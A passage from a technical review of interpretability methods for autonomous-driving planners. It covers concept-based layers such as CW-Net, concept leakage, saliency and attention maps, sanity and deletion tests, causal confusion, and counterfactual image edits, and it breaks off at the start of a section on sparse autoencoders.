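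The test car's dashboard showed the concept scores of the chosen trajectory. In the invented example, the driver would see a high score for "stop" and a low one for "approaching stopped vehicle", even though the car braked because the rejected candidate scored high on "approaching stopped vehicle". An investigator would need the scores of all 146 candidates.

### Three surprises on the test track

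Kenny and colleagues ran the road tests on a private track, with a safety driver, an engineer and a researcher in the car. They planned only the day's general program and did not stage the surprises.

The car kept stopping just before a pickup and drop-off zone, and the driver thought the zone was the reason. But the display showed a high probability for "close to another vehicle" because parked cars were nearby. When the driver took over and moved the car away from them, the probability fell and the car set off again. The parked cars explain this better than the zone does, although moving the car changed more than its distance from them.

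However, according to the methods section of the *Nature* paper, this case used a different version of CW-Net, in which the classifier runs beside the original reward layer and the concept scores have no effect on the choice. So one of the three road cases provided only an after-the-fact explanation, and it cannot support the claim that the concepts determine the driving. If anything, it supports the use of after-the-fact explanations, because the display still led the driver to a better guess.

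When the car stopped again without the traffic cone, the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose and fell almost as before. The cone was therefore not necessary for the stop. The concept unit may not have caused it either, because something earlier in the network could have both raised the score and favored braking through other units. A more direct test would be to replay the scene with that score held low for every candidate and see whether the planner still chose to stop.

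The cyclist case revealed the most serious fault. "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1 percent in every test, and over time the driver became more careful, engaging the self-driving mode at lower speeds. The emergency brake that stopped the car is a separate rule-based system that CW-Net does not cover. The display gave the driver a reason for suspicion, but the researchers only later found, through a separate analysis, that the planner was not configured to receive cyclists as input. An engineer could also have found this fault without a concept layer, by checking which classes of object the planner accepts.

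Motional and MIT describe the test locations differently. Tomov writes that the team collected data on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas. MIT News places the road tests on the track and mentions Las Vegas only as the source of scenes for an online study. Both accounts fit the *Nature* paper, which reports that the safety driver drove by hand in Las Vegas for several hours, for safety reasons, while CW-Net ran in the background, so the concept-based planner never controlled the car there.

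### The online studies

In their 2024 preprint, Kenny and colleagues reported an online study of 120 people. Mean agreement with the safety drivers' mistaken beliefs was 3.37 with the explanations and 5.46 without them. The *Nature* version replaces this study with two others.

In a study of one such planner, nine Motional employees and 30 members of the public watched recordings of a car on a track. They chose between two possible reasons for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if something changed, both before and after seeing the concept scores. Eight of the employees and 27 of the others improved, counting greater confidence in a correct answer as improvement. The result is less impressive than it looks because people choosing between two reasons will tend to move towards the one the display names, and would probably do so even if the display were wrong.

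The larger study had 99 usable participants and a control group, which saw the car's speed and steering instead of concepts. In surprising scenes, the concept group scored higher on questions about what the car had perceived (by 1.29 standard deviations), why it was acting as it was (1.00) and what it would do if the situation changed (0.61). The effect was smallest for the last kind of question, which matters most to someone who may have to take over.

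The scenes came from the Las Vegas drives, so a human was driving the car that participants judged. The researchers selected moments when the human drove much as the planner had on the track, such as braking for no visible reason. The right answer to "Why is the AV doing that?" was therefore based on an analogy with the track tests, since no planner had made the decision.

In unsurprising scenes, the concept group did worse on the "why" questions by 0.51 standard deviations. Kenny and colleagues report no significant difference after correcting for multiple comparisons. But with groups of 51 and 48, a gap of that size would have a *p*-value of roughly 0.01 without the correction, so we can't yet conclude that the explanations do no harm in ordinary driving.

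### Whether a unit detects what its name says

Kenny and colleagues call the explanations "causally faithful" because the reward layer has no other input. This is correct for the version with the concept layer in the decision path, where the scores determine which candidate wins. But "the planner braked because it took this for an approach to a stopped vehicle" is a stronger claim, which is true only if the unit detects approaches to stopped vehicles.

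The preprint and the *Nature* paper both report that the classifier averaged 54 percent accuracy, 23 percent precision (the share of detections that are real) and 77 percent recall (the share of real cases detected) on held-out data. In the preprint's tables, precision was 20 percent for "approaching stopped vehicle", 10 percent for "close to another vehicle" and zero for "close to cyclist".

Precision is low partly because the situations are rare. If 2 percent of scenes involved an approach to a stopped vehicle, a unit with 77 percent recall and 20 percent precision would fire in about 8 percent of scenes. It would still be informative, because each firing would raise the probability of a stopped vehicle from 2 to 20 percent. The accuracy figure is harder to excuse, because a unit that never fired would be right 90 percent of the time for a situation that occurs in one scene out of ten.

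This makes the traffic cone case ambiguous. Kenny and colleagues interpret it as a hallucination, in which the planner matched the scene to training examples of stopped vehicles. But if four out of five of the unit's firings occur without the label, it may have learned something broader, such as places where human drivers tend to slow down. The display and the braking would be the same under either explanation, but the planner would need a different repair.

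The *Nature* paper argues that inaccurate concepts are often the most useful ones, since a concept that the classifier cannot separate may be one that the planner has not learned. The cyclist case fits this well, but a score near zero can also mean that the planner represents cyclists in a way that the classifier failed to pick up, and nobody can tell from the dashboard which explanation is right. In the preprint's tests, the cyclist unit had almost no ability to detect cyclists, so its low reading on the track was evidence about the system in general, not about that particular cyclist.

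CW-Net also leaves most of the planner unexplained. It doesn't show why a concept score is high, since everything up to *E* is the original black box, and it doesn't cover the trajectory generator either. If all 146 candidates are bad, the reward layer picks the least bad, and the concept scores can't show that a better path was missing. The preprint mentions a fourth road case that the researchers left out after finding that the generator had failed.

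### Information that leaks through the concept scores

CW-Net's driving performance is a reason to doubt that each unit carries only the concept it is named after. Replacing the reward layer changed the planner's scores on the nuPlan driving benchmark by less than 1 percent. In the eight-concept version, the labels allow three directions, two speeds, and a yes or no for each of three situations, which makes 48 combinations, but the planner has to rank 146 candidates. If the units carried only yes or no, many candidates would tie and the driving would presumably suffer. It did not, so *R*′ almost certainly uses fine gradations in the units' scores. Some of these gradations may be real differences of degree, such as one path leading more directly towards a stopped car than another, but others may have nothing to do with the concept.

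Researchers call this concept leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga gives a definition in terms of mutual information, *I*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A concept leaks information about the task when

*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

where *C* is the true label, *Ĉ* the unit's score and *Y* the output. A unit can also leak information about the other concepts.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), a model must tell odd digits from even ones using only the concepts "4" and "5", on images that contain neither digit. Both labels are always "no", so they carry no information about the answer, yet graded scores predict it better than yes-or-no values do. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) confirmed the effect on datasets whose concept labels carried no information about the output. Graded scores still gave high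 accuracy, but rounding them to yes or no reduced it to about 50 percent, which is chance. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used saliency methods and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in many recent image models. These models compute their concept scores as a matrix times the image features, *W*_c *f*(*x*), and then apply another matrix to get the answer. Two matrices in a row are equivalent to one, so the concepts impose hardly any constraint. When the concepts were random strings of letters, such models still classified more than 85 percent of images correctly in a 100-class test, and terms from Roman law also worked. Tapli and colleagues recommend adding a non-linear step before the concept scores. CW-Net avoids this failure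 because its classifier and reward layer are already non-linear, but non-linear models can leak too.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 may not prevent leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) states that models with rounded scores cannot leak by definition, provided that the concepts and the task are trained separately. But *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* warns that leakage may occur whatever form the concepts take. The warning seems justified, because even a rounded score can be wrong in a systematic way that helps with the task. In CW-Net, rounding would also bring back the ties between candidates. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead argues for a principle from information theory, under which a representation should keep everything about its concept and as little else as possible.

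A low leakage score can be misleading, because a model can get one by bypassing its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored four designs on leakage, measured as how much more information a predicted concept gave about the output than the concept's true value did. The standard bottleneck scored 0.052 and the leakiest design 0.108. One design scored 0.002, close to perfect, but only because it predicted the output from the image instead of from its concepts.

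*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by giving each image another image's concept labels, retraining the model and measuring its accuracy. The shuffled labels are meaningless, so any accuracy above chance must come from leakage. The test would also suit CW-Net, where it would mean shuffling the scenario labels and retraining only *C* and *R*′. This would take little compute because the rest of the planner stays fixed. If the driving scores again came within 1 percent of the original, the concept names would have contributed nothing to them.

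### Incomplete concept lists

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage is often necessary, because a list of concepts rarely contains everything the task requires. For example, a model given a list that omits scales cannot recognize reptiles unless it gets that information some other way. In an experiment that used only 22 concepts to classify bird photographs, a model trained to prevent leakage identified 48 percent of the birds, while a model with 500 additional unnamed units identified 73 percent and had about equally accurate concept scores.

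The argument is especially strong for driving. CW-Net's eight-concept version has no unit for pedestrians or traffic lights. If none of its units leaked, it would choose the same trajectory whether a light was red or green, as long as the eight labels stayed the same. If a planner with only those concepts does obey traffic lights, it must get the information through a unit named for something else. Leakage may therefore keep the car safe while the dashboard shows the wrong reason for the stop.

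Espinosa Zarlenga's remedy allows leakage but keeps it separate from the named concepts. During training, the model is sometimes given the correct concept values and penalized if its prediction is still wrong. This teaches it to use the named units for what they can express and the unnamed ones for the rest. With the penalty, the model with 500 unnamed units gave its concepts nearly the same importance as the leak-free model did. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted units for each bird species, compared with 2.0 without the penalty.

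Espinosa Zarlenga also says that a partial explanation is still useful, which is surely right for a safety driver. But an investigator needs to know how much the explanation leaves out. If the unnamed units are separate, their values can be logged, and an engineer can hold them fixed while changing the named concepts, or the reverse, to find out which determined a particular decision. CW-Net does not allow this test, because its named scores may also contain unnamed information.

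Another response is to use a longer list of concepts. Kenny and colleagues suggest adding concepts to CW-Net, perhaps without human labels, and researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts in a model after training. A longer list carries more information, but it can also stop being a bottleneck, as a model trained on driving video shows.

### Concepts from driving video

CW-Net starts from detected objects, while the concept model that Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023) built in *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* starts from camera images. They collected 643 short scene descriptions, such as "a photo of a car driving on a highway", some written by people and some by the language model GPT-3.5. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, scores each video frame by its similarity to each description. Another network uses the sequence of scores to predict the steering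 angle or the distance to the car in front.

Two features of the design weaken the explanations. First, the network that makes the prediction also receives the car's recent speed, steering and following distance, which are excellent predictors of the next value and bypass the concepts. Second, the concept layer is larger than the image embedding it is supposed to narrow. The CLIP embedding in these experiments has 512 numbers, and each of the 643 concept scores is a weighted sum of them, apart from a scaling factor. The scores can therefore preserve everything in the embedding, regardless of which concept descriptions are used.

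The results are consistent with that suspicion. On highway video, the average error in following distance was 0.97 metres with all 643 concepts and 7.95 metres with the CLIP embedding itself. The concepts can't have added information about the image, so they must have made the network easier to train. With 100 concepts picked at random, the error fell to 0.22 metres. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that many of the descriptions were near-duplicates, and they may be right. But if a random selection works better than the full list, the meaning of the individual concepts probably matters little to the prediction. For steering, the error was higher with the full list (0.7) than with the embedding (0.03).

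To check the explanations, the researchers showed crowdworkers short clips along with the three most frequent concepts. By majority vote, at least one concept was correct in 94 percent of clips from one dataset and 90 percent from the other. All three were correct in only 23 percent of individual ratings for the first dataset and 19 percent for the second. These ratings measure whether the concepts describe the scene, but they don't show whether the concepts influenced the steering.

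Single-frame descriptions are also poorly suited to driving. *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (2025) points out that ordinary concept bottlenecks don't model change over time, and that methods that link video to language tend to miss position and direction. For example, "a pedestrian crossing" is a different reason for braking depending on whether the pedestrian is entering or leaving the lane.

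### Examples in place of names

CW-Net grew out of the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net), which Kenny, Tucker and Shah presented in 2023 in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*. PW-Net wraps around a trained agent and forces the agent to decide by comparing its situation with prototypes, which are example situations that people have chosen to represent a concept. If the car turns left, the explanation is that its situation was most like a stored example of turning left. The wrapped agents performed no worse than the originals, and in a user study, PW-Net helped people judge when to trust the agents better than standard explanation methods did.

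An investigator can compare a stored example with the crash, whereas a concept name refers to thousands of labeled scenes that nobody will review. But the resemblance can be hard to interpret, because two scenes may share a wet road, a parked van and a left turn, and the similarity score doesn't show which of these mattered. Someone also has to choose the prototypes by hand, which *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as infeasible in some domains. That paper finds them automatically and names driving simulation as a next step.

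### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The best-known argument for building explanations into a model comes from a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who urged people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. Kenny and colleagues cite the article for the point that after-the-fact methods cannot guarantee faithfulness. Rudin reasoned that an explanation that matched the black box on every input would be equivalent to it, making the black box unnecessary. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and its users don't know which. Rudin also argued that interpretable models are not generally less accurate, especially when the input already consists of meaningful features.

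The reasoning applies to explanations meant to imitate a whole model, but less to a counterfactual test, which doesn't imitate anything. Removing the traffic cone gave a reliable answer to one question about one stop, even though the rest of the planner remained opaque.

The evidence from concept models on accuracy is mixed. Tapli and colleagues report that concept bottlenecks are often less accurate than a simple classifier on the same image features, and they reduce the gap by training the bottleneck to imitate that classifier. CW-Net lost almost no performance, which seems to support Rudin, unless it kept that performance through leakage, which would make it less interpretable than its labels suggest.

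CW-Net is only a partial example of what Rudin recommends, because a person can follow its last step but none of the earlier ones. DeepDriving's hand-written controller came closer, although its 13 input numbers also came from a neural network.

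## Heatmaps and edited images for models that drive from cameras

Most models that drive from camera images have no concept layer to read. Engineers usually explain these models' decisions with a saliency map, laid over the camera image as a heatmap. It requires no change to the model, and a person can read it at a glance. People therefore tend to judge heatmaps by eye, which has turned out to be a poor test.

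### Gradients and layer activations

One way to compute a saliency map is to measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. If *S*(*x*) is the steering angle for image *x*, the map is the gradient

*E*(*x*) = ∂*S*/∂*x*

A single backward pass through the network gives the heatmap value for every pixel. If the network outputs a whole trajectory, engineers first have to reduce it to one number, such as the distance covered in three seconds, and the heatmap depends on which number they choose.

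Gradients can miss an obvious cause. Suppose that a model brakes with strength *S* = min(1, 2*p*), where *p* is how much of a pedestrian is visible, from 0 to 1. When the whole pedestrian is visible, the car brakes fully and a slight change in *p* makes no difference. The gradient is zero, although the pedestrian is the only reason for braking. A method called Integrated Gradients solves this by adding up the gradients on the way from a baseline image *x̄* to the real one:

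*E*_IG(*x*) = (*x* − *x̄*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x̄* + α(*x* − *x̄*))/∂*x* dα

With a baseline of *p* = 0, the pedestrian now gets a score of 1, which accounts for all of the braking. But the first factor is zero wherever the image matches the baseline, so if the baseline is black, as it often is, the black parts of a car score zero however much they matter to the decision.

Nvidia's engineers used layer activations instead of gradients. Their PilotNet, an early end-to-end model, turned a front camera image into a steering command. Its five convolutional layers produced feature maps, which are grids showing where in the image each learned pattern occurs. Three further layers turned the last maps into the command. *VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016) averages the feature maps of each layer into a single grid. It then enlarges the deepest grid to the size of the one before it, multiplies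 the two cell by cell, and repeats this with the result until it reaches the image. The deep grids contain mostly relevant information but are coarse, and the early ones add detail. The method was fast enough to run in the test car.

The mathematics in the same paper also shows what the method leaves out. The contribution of a pixel *X* to the last convolutional layer is a sum over all paths *P* through the network:

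φ(*X*) = γ(*X*) Σ_P Π_e [ *a*_e / (*a*_e + *b*_e) ] · *w*_e

Here γ(*X*) is the pixel's value, and *a*_e, *b*_e and *w*_e are the activation, bias and weight at each connection on the path. VisualBackProp computes only γ(*X*) Σ_P Π_e *a*_e, times a constant. The weights affect it only through the activations, so it can't distinguish a connection that strengthens the next unit from one that suppresses it. It also ignores the three layers that compute the steering command, so replacing their weights with random numbers would make the car steer at random without changing the heatmap.

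Nvidia researchers tested whether the highlighted regions affected steering in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017). They shifted the highlighted pixels sideways in 200 images and left the rest in place. The steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image, and much more than when they shifted only the background. This counterfactual test is good evidence that PilotNet steered by the regions its maps highlighted. It doesn't confirm the maps' fine outlines, because the researchers first widened the highlighted regions by 30 pixels. The result is also a median over the 200 images, so it doesn't show that the map for any single image is accurate.

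### Attention maps

Some networks compute weights for different parts of the image as they drive, and engineers can display these weights as an attention map. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, divided the processed image into a grid of 10 by 20 cells. Their network gives each cell *i* a weight

α_i = exp(*f*(*x*_i, *h*)) / Σ_j exp(*f*(*x*_j, *h*))

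where *x*_i is the cell's content and *h* summarizes the previous frames. The weights sum to 1, and the network multiplies each cell by its weight before using it to steer. A cell with a weight near zero can therefore hardly affect the steering. A high weight only lets the content through, and later layers may still ignore it. Kim and Canny noticed that their network attended to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand.

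A masking step then filters the attention map. A program draws 500 random points from the map, groups neighbouring points into blobs, blacks out each blob in the camera image and runs the network again. If blacking out a blob doesn't change the network's output, the program removes that blob from the display.

To use this method after a crash, an investigator would need to change the filter so that it keeps every blob whose removal changes the output in either direction. Kim and Canny describe measuring how much less accurate the steering becomes, compared with the human driver's, when a blob is removed. If a patch of glare made the car swerve, removing it would make the steering more accurate, so the filter would discard the cause of the swerve.

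Recent driving models differ in how well attention indicates influence. *VLG-Drive* (2026) replaced the most attended 5 percent of cells with the average content of the same camera, which moved the planned positions by 0.717 metres. Replacing the same number of random cells moved them by 0.066 metres. *Discrete-WAM* (2026) reports steady attention to the sky and interprets it mainly as the network using those cells as spare storage. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that when the driving model Omnidrive planned a path, only 4 percent of the attention in its final layer went to the image and the rest went to text. The paper concludes that the planner depends heavily on text. This may be right, but the sky example shows why a share of attention can't establish it without an intervention like the one in *VLG-Drive*.

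### Where, but not what or why

Even an accurate heatmap shows only where the influential pixels are. A camera model could learn to respond to a police officer's raised palm at a green light, unlike a planner that receives only a box for the officer. But a bright patch on the officer would look much the same whether the model had recognized the gesture, noticed a pedestrian near the lane, or mistaken the uniform for a road sign. Many heatmaps also don't show the direction of the effect, so the patch could mark a reason to brake or to keep going.

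Heatmaps can be more specific if they explain something narrower than the whole decision. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), for example, traces individual features inside a model back to the camera image.

A heatmap can look sensible even when the model ignores the highlighted object. People, vehicles and lane markings have sharp outlines, and some saliency methods highlight sharp outlines whatever the network has learned.

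### Sanity checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) designed two tests for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. In the other, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them without learning anything general about the images. If a map looks the same for one of these networks as for a normally trained one, it can't be showing what the normally trained network learned.

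Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which applies gradients to the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the image, failed because its maps barely changed no matter how many layers the researchers randomized. The maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Nie and Zhang (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, observed that these maps also stay almost the same when used to explain a different answer.

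After randomization, the Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird, but their pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. A viewer could easily have mistaken them for valid explanations.

Later research has made the verdicts on particular methods less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the randomization test depend on the images, and that Guided Backpropagation also passed on specially constructed tasks. *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a study of road-scene recognition, adds that some layers of an oversized network contribute little to the output. Randomizing such a layer should barely change a faithful map. A method can therefore fail the test because of the network, so it makes sense to run the test on the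 driving model being audited instead of relying on published lists of good methods.

PilotNet's maps would fail the first step of the randomization test because VisualBackProp ignores the layers nearest the output. They still did well in the pixel-shift test. This was possible because the convolutional layers had learned to respond mainly to things that matter for steering, so almost any summary of their activity would highlight the right places. The same method could mislead on a larger model whose early layers serve many purposes.

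In 2026, researchers still often compare heatmaps by eye. *TuringPAI* (2026) shows Integrated Gradients maps for two versions of a driving VLA in two left turns. Both versions highlight the car ahead, a cyclist and a pedestrian, but one version's highlights are less scattered. *TuringPAI* presents this only as a qualitative difference, which is fair, because an Integrated Gradients map can still show the outline of a bird when the network's weights are random.

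### Deletion tests on driving models

A stronger check is to remove the highlighted regions and see whether the trajectory changes. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, built a saliency method around this idea and applied it to UniAD and two other end-to-end planners. They divide all six camera images into small regions and search for the set *S* with the highest value of

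*F*(*S*) = −λ₁ ‖*ŷ*(*S*) − *ŷ*‖ + λ₂ ‖*ŷ*(*V* \ *S*) − *ŷ*‖

where *ŷ* is the original trajectory, *ŷ*(*S*) is the trajectory when only the regions in *S* are visible, and *V* \ *S* is everything else. A good set is enough to reproduce the trajectory on its own, and the trajectory changes a lot without it.

The researchers then removed regions in order of importance and measured how closely the trajectory still matched the original. On UniAD, the new method had a deletion score of 0.154 (lower is better), compared with 0.340 for RISE, an older method based on random masks. The comparison favors the new method because its search optimizes nearly the same quantity that the test measures.

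The search took about 21 minutes for one moment of driving with UniAD, which is too slow to help a passenger during a drive but fast enough for a crash investigation.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the maps contain information about planning errors. They summarized each map by how its highlights were spread within and between the cameras, and computed a risk score from these numbers alone. Given one scene in which the planned path hit an obstacle and one in which it didn't, the score ranked the first as riskier about 77 percent of the time. Scores based on the number and layout of objects in the scene did so only 55 to 64 percent of the time, so the maps must reflect something about the planner beyond the complexity of the scene. The score could help engineers choose which recordings to review, but it doesn't validate the map for any particular crash.

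Deletion tests have their own weakness, because cameras never record a street with pieces missing. The trajectory may change because of the hole itself rather than the content that was removed. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, reviews research showing that filling the holes with a fixed value can distort the results, and notes that the size of the removed pieces also matters. It also describes an experiment by Hooker and colleagues, who removed the highlighted pixels and retrained the network each time, so that it had been trained on images with holes. Several saliency methods then did little better than a random ranking of pixels.

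### Causal confusion

A heatmap can pass all of these checks and still mislead if the model has learned the wrong cue. In 2019 de Haan and colleagues showed that models trained to copy an expert can treat an effect of the expert's action as its cause. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites their example of a dashboard light, visible to the camera, that comes on whenever the human driver brakes. In the training data, the light predicts continued braking better than pedestrians or traffic signals do, so a model can learn to brake when the light is on. Once the model drives by itself, nobody presses the pedal, so the light stays off and the car doesn't stop.

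A faithful heatmap of this model would highlight the light, and a reader who knew that the light and braking go together might well find that reasonable. The mistake is even harder to see when the false cue is close to the real one. If a model has learned to stop for the brake lights of queued cars instead of the red signal above them, one highlighted patch may cover both. The map would look right until the car was first in line at a red signal, with no brake lights ahead of it.

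Guo and colleagues tested whether influence alone can reveal such errors. They generated 400 artificial scenes and wrote a simple planner that brakes for real hazards and also, wrongly, for roadside mailboxes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mailboxes had an average influence of 0.84 and the vehicles in the car's way 0.76. Flagging every highly influential object as a false cue caught 92 percent of the false cues, but only 34 percent of the flagged objects were false cues. The method measured influence correctly but couldn't show which influences were justified.

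They therefore added an outside standard for whether an object could physically matter, based on its class, its time to collision and its overlap with the car's path. With this addition, 95 percent of the flagged objects were false cues. On SparseDrive, a real end-to-end planner, road users that could matter had on average 9.5 times as much influence as those that could not. But in some frames, an irrelevant road user moved the planned path as much as a relevant one.

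The outside standard has a serious gap because the formula would rate a police officer standing still beside the lane as irrelevant, since the officer is not in the car's path and will never collide with it. If the planner obeyed the officer's raised palm, the audit would flag the officer as a false cue. Guo and colleagues also propose hiding flagged objects from the planner while it drives, which here would make the car ignore the officer.

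### The car's own speed

Besides images, planners usually receive the car's current speed and a navigation command, and sometimes the car's recent path. Speed is an especially easy shortcut for a planner to learn, because a car that has begun to slow down will probably keep slowing. Waymo had to hide the car's past positions in half of ChauffeurNet's training examples for a similar reason.

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) recount in *Driving on Memory* that simple networks with no camera input achieved competitive scores from this information on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives. Newer benchmarks were supposed to prevent this. To test whether they do, the researchers replaced the camera input of the planner DrivoR with stored image features from earlier drives at the same place. The planner could learn from these features where the road and crosswalks were, but nothing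 about the current traffic. The researchers briefly retrained it on this input and compared the scores.

| What the planner received besides its own motion and a command | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive score |
|---|---|---|
| Current camera images | 93.7 | 61.0 |
| Memories of earlier drives | 91.1 | 34.7 |
| No images | 72.9 | 11.6 |

On NAVSIM, the planner did almost as well without information about surrounding traffic. Löwens and colleagues looked at scenes in which it had stopped at a red light or before a crosswalk. In most of them, the human driver had already begun to brake when the test started, and the planner could infer this from the car's motion. NAVSIM covers only the next four seconds, so continuing to brake was enough. The score fell sharply without traffic information in Bench2Drive, where the car starts from a standstill and the model drives a whole route in a simulator.

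The experiment shows that a planner can score well on NAVSIM without seeing the traffic. The camera-based DrivoR may still take the traffic into account, and the Bench2Drive results suggest that it does.

A heatmap can't reveal such a shortcut, because it covers only the camera image and speed is a separate input. VisualBackProp also rescales every map to run from 0 to 1, so there is always a brightest spot, even if the image contributed very little. Suppose that a car is slowing down as it approaches a red light, and that 95 percent of its braking follows from its speed. The heatmap might show a bright patch on the light, but that patch would correctly explain only the other 5 percent. Before looking at any heatmap, an engineer should therefore swap in camera images of a similar road with a green light, keep the recorded speed, and check how much of the braking remains.

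### Editing an image until the decision changes

Instead of marking the pixels that matter, researchers can search for the smallest change to the scene that would have changed the decision. Two methods from the research group of the car-parts supplier Valeo, STEEX (2022) and OCTET (2023), do this with generative models. A generator *G* turns a list of numbers *z* into a realistic street image. The search begins with the numbers *z*₀ that reproduce the original photograph and looks for

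*z*\* = argmin_z [ *L*(*M*(*G*(*z*)), *y*′) + λ · *d*(*z*, *z*₀) ]

The first term is small when the driving model *M* makes the desired decision *y*′, for example "go" instead of "stop". The second is small when the new image is close to the original. Because both networks are differentiable, the computer can follow the gradient in small steps towards a solution.

The generator limits the search to recognizable street scenes. If the search could change each pixel freely, it would usually find faint noise that flips the decision but means nothing to a person. STEEX keeps the scene's layout fixed and changes the appearance of its parts, such as the color of a traffic light. OCTET treats the scene as a collection of objects and can also move them.

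An edited image can show *what* mattered to the model's decision, which a heatmap leaves open. If changing only the traffic light to green makes the car go, the decision depended on the light's color. If the smallest edit that makes the car go instead darkens the brake lights of the queued cars ahead, the model may have learned the wrong cue.

However, a flawed edit can make the test misleading. If the generator removes a pedestrian but leaves a shadow on the road, the car could still brake because of the shadow. A leftover blur could also make it swerve. Generators learn which things occur together, so an edit that turns the light green might also brighten the whole street. If the car has several cameras, the edit has to be consistent across all of them and over time. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), which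 removes objects to test a model's written reasons, therefore masks the object separately in every view and frame and has people correct the masks.

Even a perfect edit shows only one way to change the decision, and there may be others. A car that stops for both a red light and a pedestrian might need both edited before it goes, but a search for the smallest change could find that an unrelated edit, such as a different road surface, also makes it go. An investigator can use the search to find hypotheses and then test each one with a simple, targeted edit.

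### Training feature maps to differ

All the methods so far explain a finished model. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* tries to train a model whose heatmaps will be more informative. It adds a term to the training of TCP, an end-to-end model that uses one front camera:

*L*_div = − Σ_ij max( *ŝ*¹_ij, *ŝ*²_ij, …, *ŝ*ⁿ_ij )

Here *ŝ*ˡ_ij is the share of feature map *l*'s activity that falls on position (*i*, *j*), scaled down for maps that are weak overall. The sum is largest when each map concentrates on a different position, because if all the maps peak at the same position, only one of them counts. Minimizing *L*_div therefore spreads the maps' activity across different positions.

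The model clearly drove better in the CARLA simulator:

| CARLA result | TCP | TCP with the new term |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score, validation routes | 53.1 | 61.9 |
| Red-light violations per km, validation routes | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Stop-sign violations per km, validation routes | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Driving score, public leaderboard | 58.6 | 70.7 |
| Route completion, public leaderboard | 83.1% | 95.6% |

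The leaderboard result is more convincing because its routes are secret. The researchers tried six strengths for the new term on the validation routes, and four scored below TCP's 53.1.

The evidence for better explanations is much weaker. The researchers compared heatmaps with boxes drawn around pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. In one simulated town, the share of the boxes that the heatmap covered rose from 9 to 30 percent, and the other three towns gave similar results. But a heatmap can cover more of the boxes just by getting larger, and one that filled the whole image would cover them completely. The share of the *heatmap* that lay inside the boxes stayed at about 2 percent, so the heatmap must have become roughly three times as large. Its overlap with the road surface also rose, from about 0.02 to between 0.30 and 0.41, which supports this.

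The paper also correlates the strength of the heatmap with the steering command and reports positive correlations for the new model and negative ones for TCP. Steering runs from −1 to 1, so the sign shows only which way the car was turning when the heatmap was strong. For one of the model's two steering outputs, the correlation was weaker than TCP's (0.12 against −0.22). By the paper's own figures, the new model explains a third as much of the variation in that output as TCP does, although the text says three times as much.

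Overlap with labeled objects measures plausibility, since a heatmap scores well for highlighting what a person would look at, whether or not the model used it. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar standard to a model that outputs an action along with reasons from a list of 21, counting an answer as correct when both the action and the reason match human labels. The part of the network that gives the reasons receives the chosen action as input, so that part can produce a reason that fits the action without having helped choose it.

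To show that the new term improved the explanations as well as the driving, the researchers could have blacked out pedestrians whom only the new model's heatmap covers and rerun both models. If the maps are faithful, only the new model should drive differently.

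## Finding concepts inside a trained model with sparse autoencoders

Heatmaps highlight an object without showing what the planner represented the object as. If the model has that information, it is in the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Unlike a concept layer, a sparse autoencoder is applied to a model that has already been trained. It is used to search for concepts the model has learned, which people then try to name.

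### Why single neurons are hard to name

Interpreting a network one neuron at a time usually fails because a neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. As *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains, an interpretable feature is more plausibly a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many such patterns. Researchers call this superposition, and it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons.

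If two neurons have to represent three things, they might encode a truck ahead as (1, 0), a red light as (−0.5, 0.87) and a cyclist as (−0.5, −0.87). When the first neuron reads −0.5, the cause could be the light or the cyclist, so no single concept describes that neuron well. The two readings together identify the cause if only one of the three is present. If the light and the cyclist appear at once, the readings add up to (−1, 0), which matches none of the three.

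### How the autoencoder separates features

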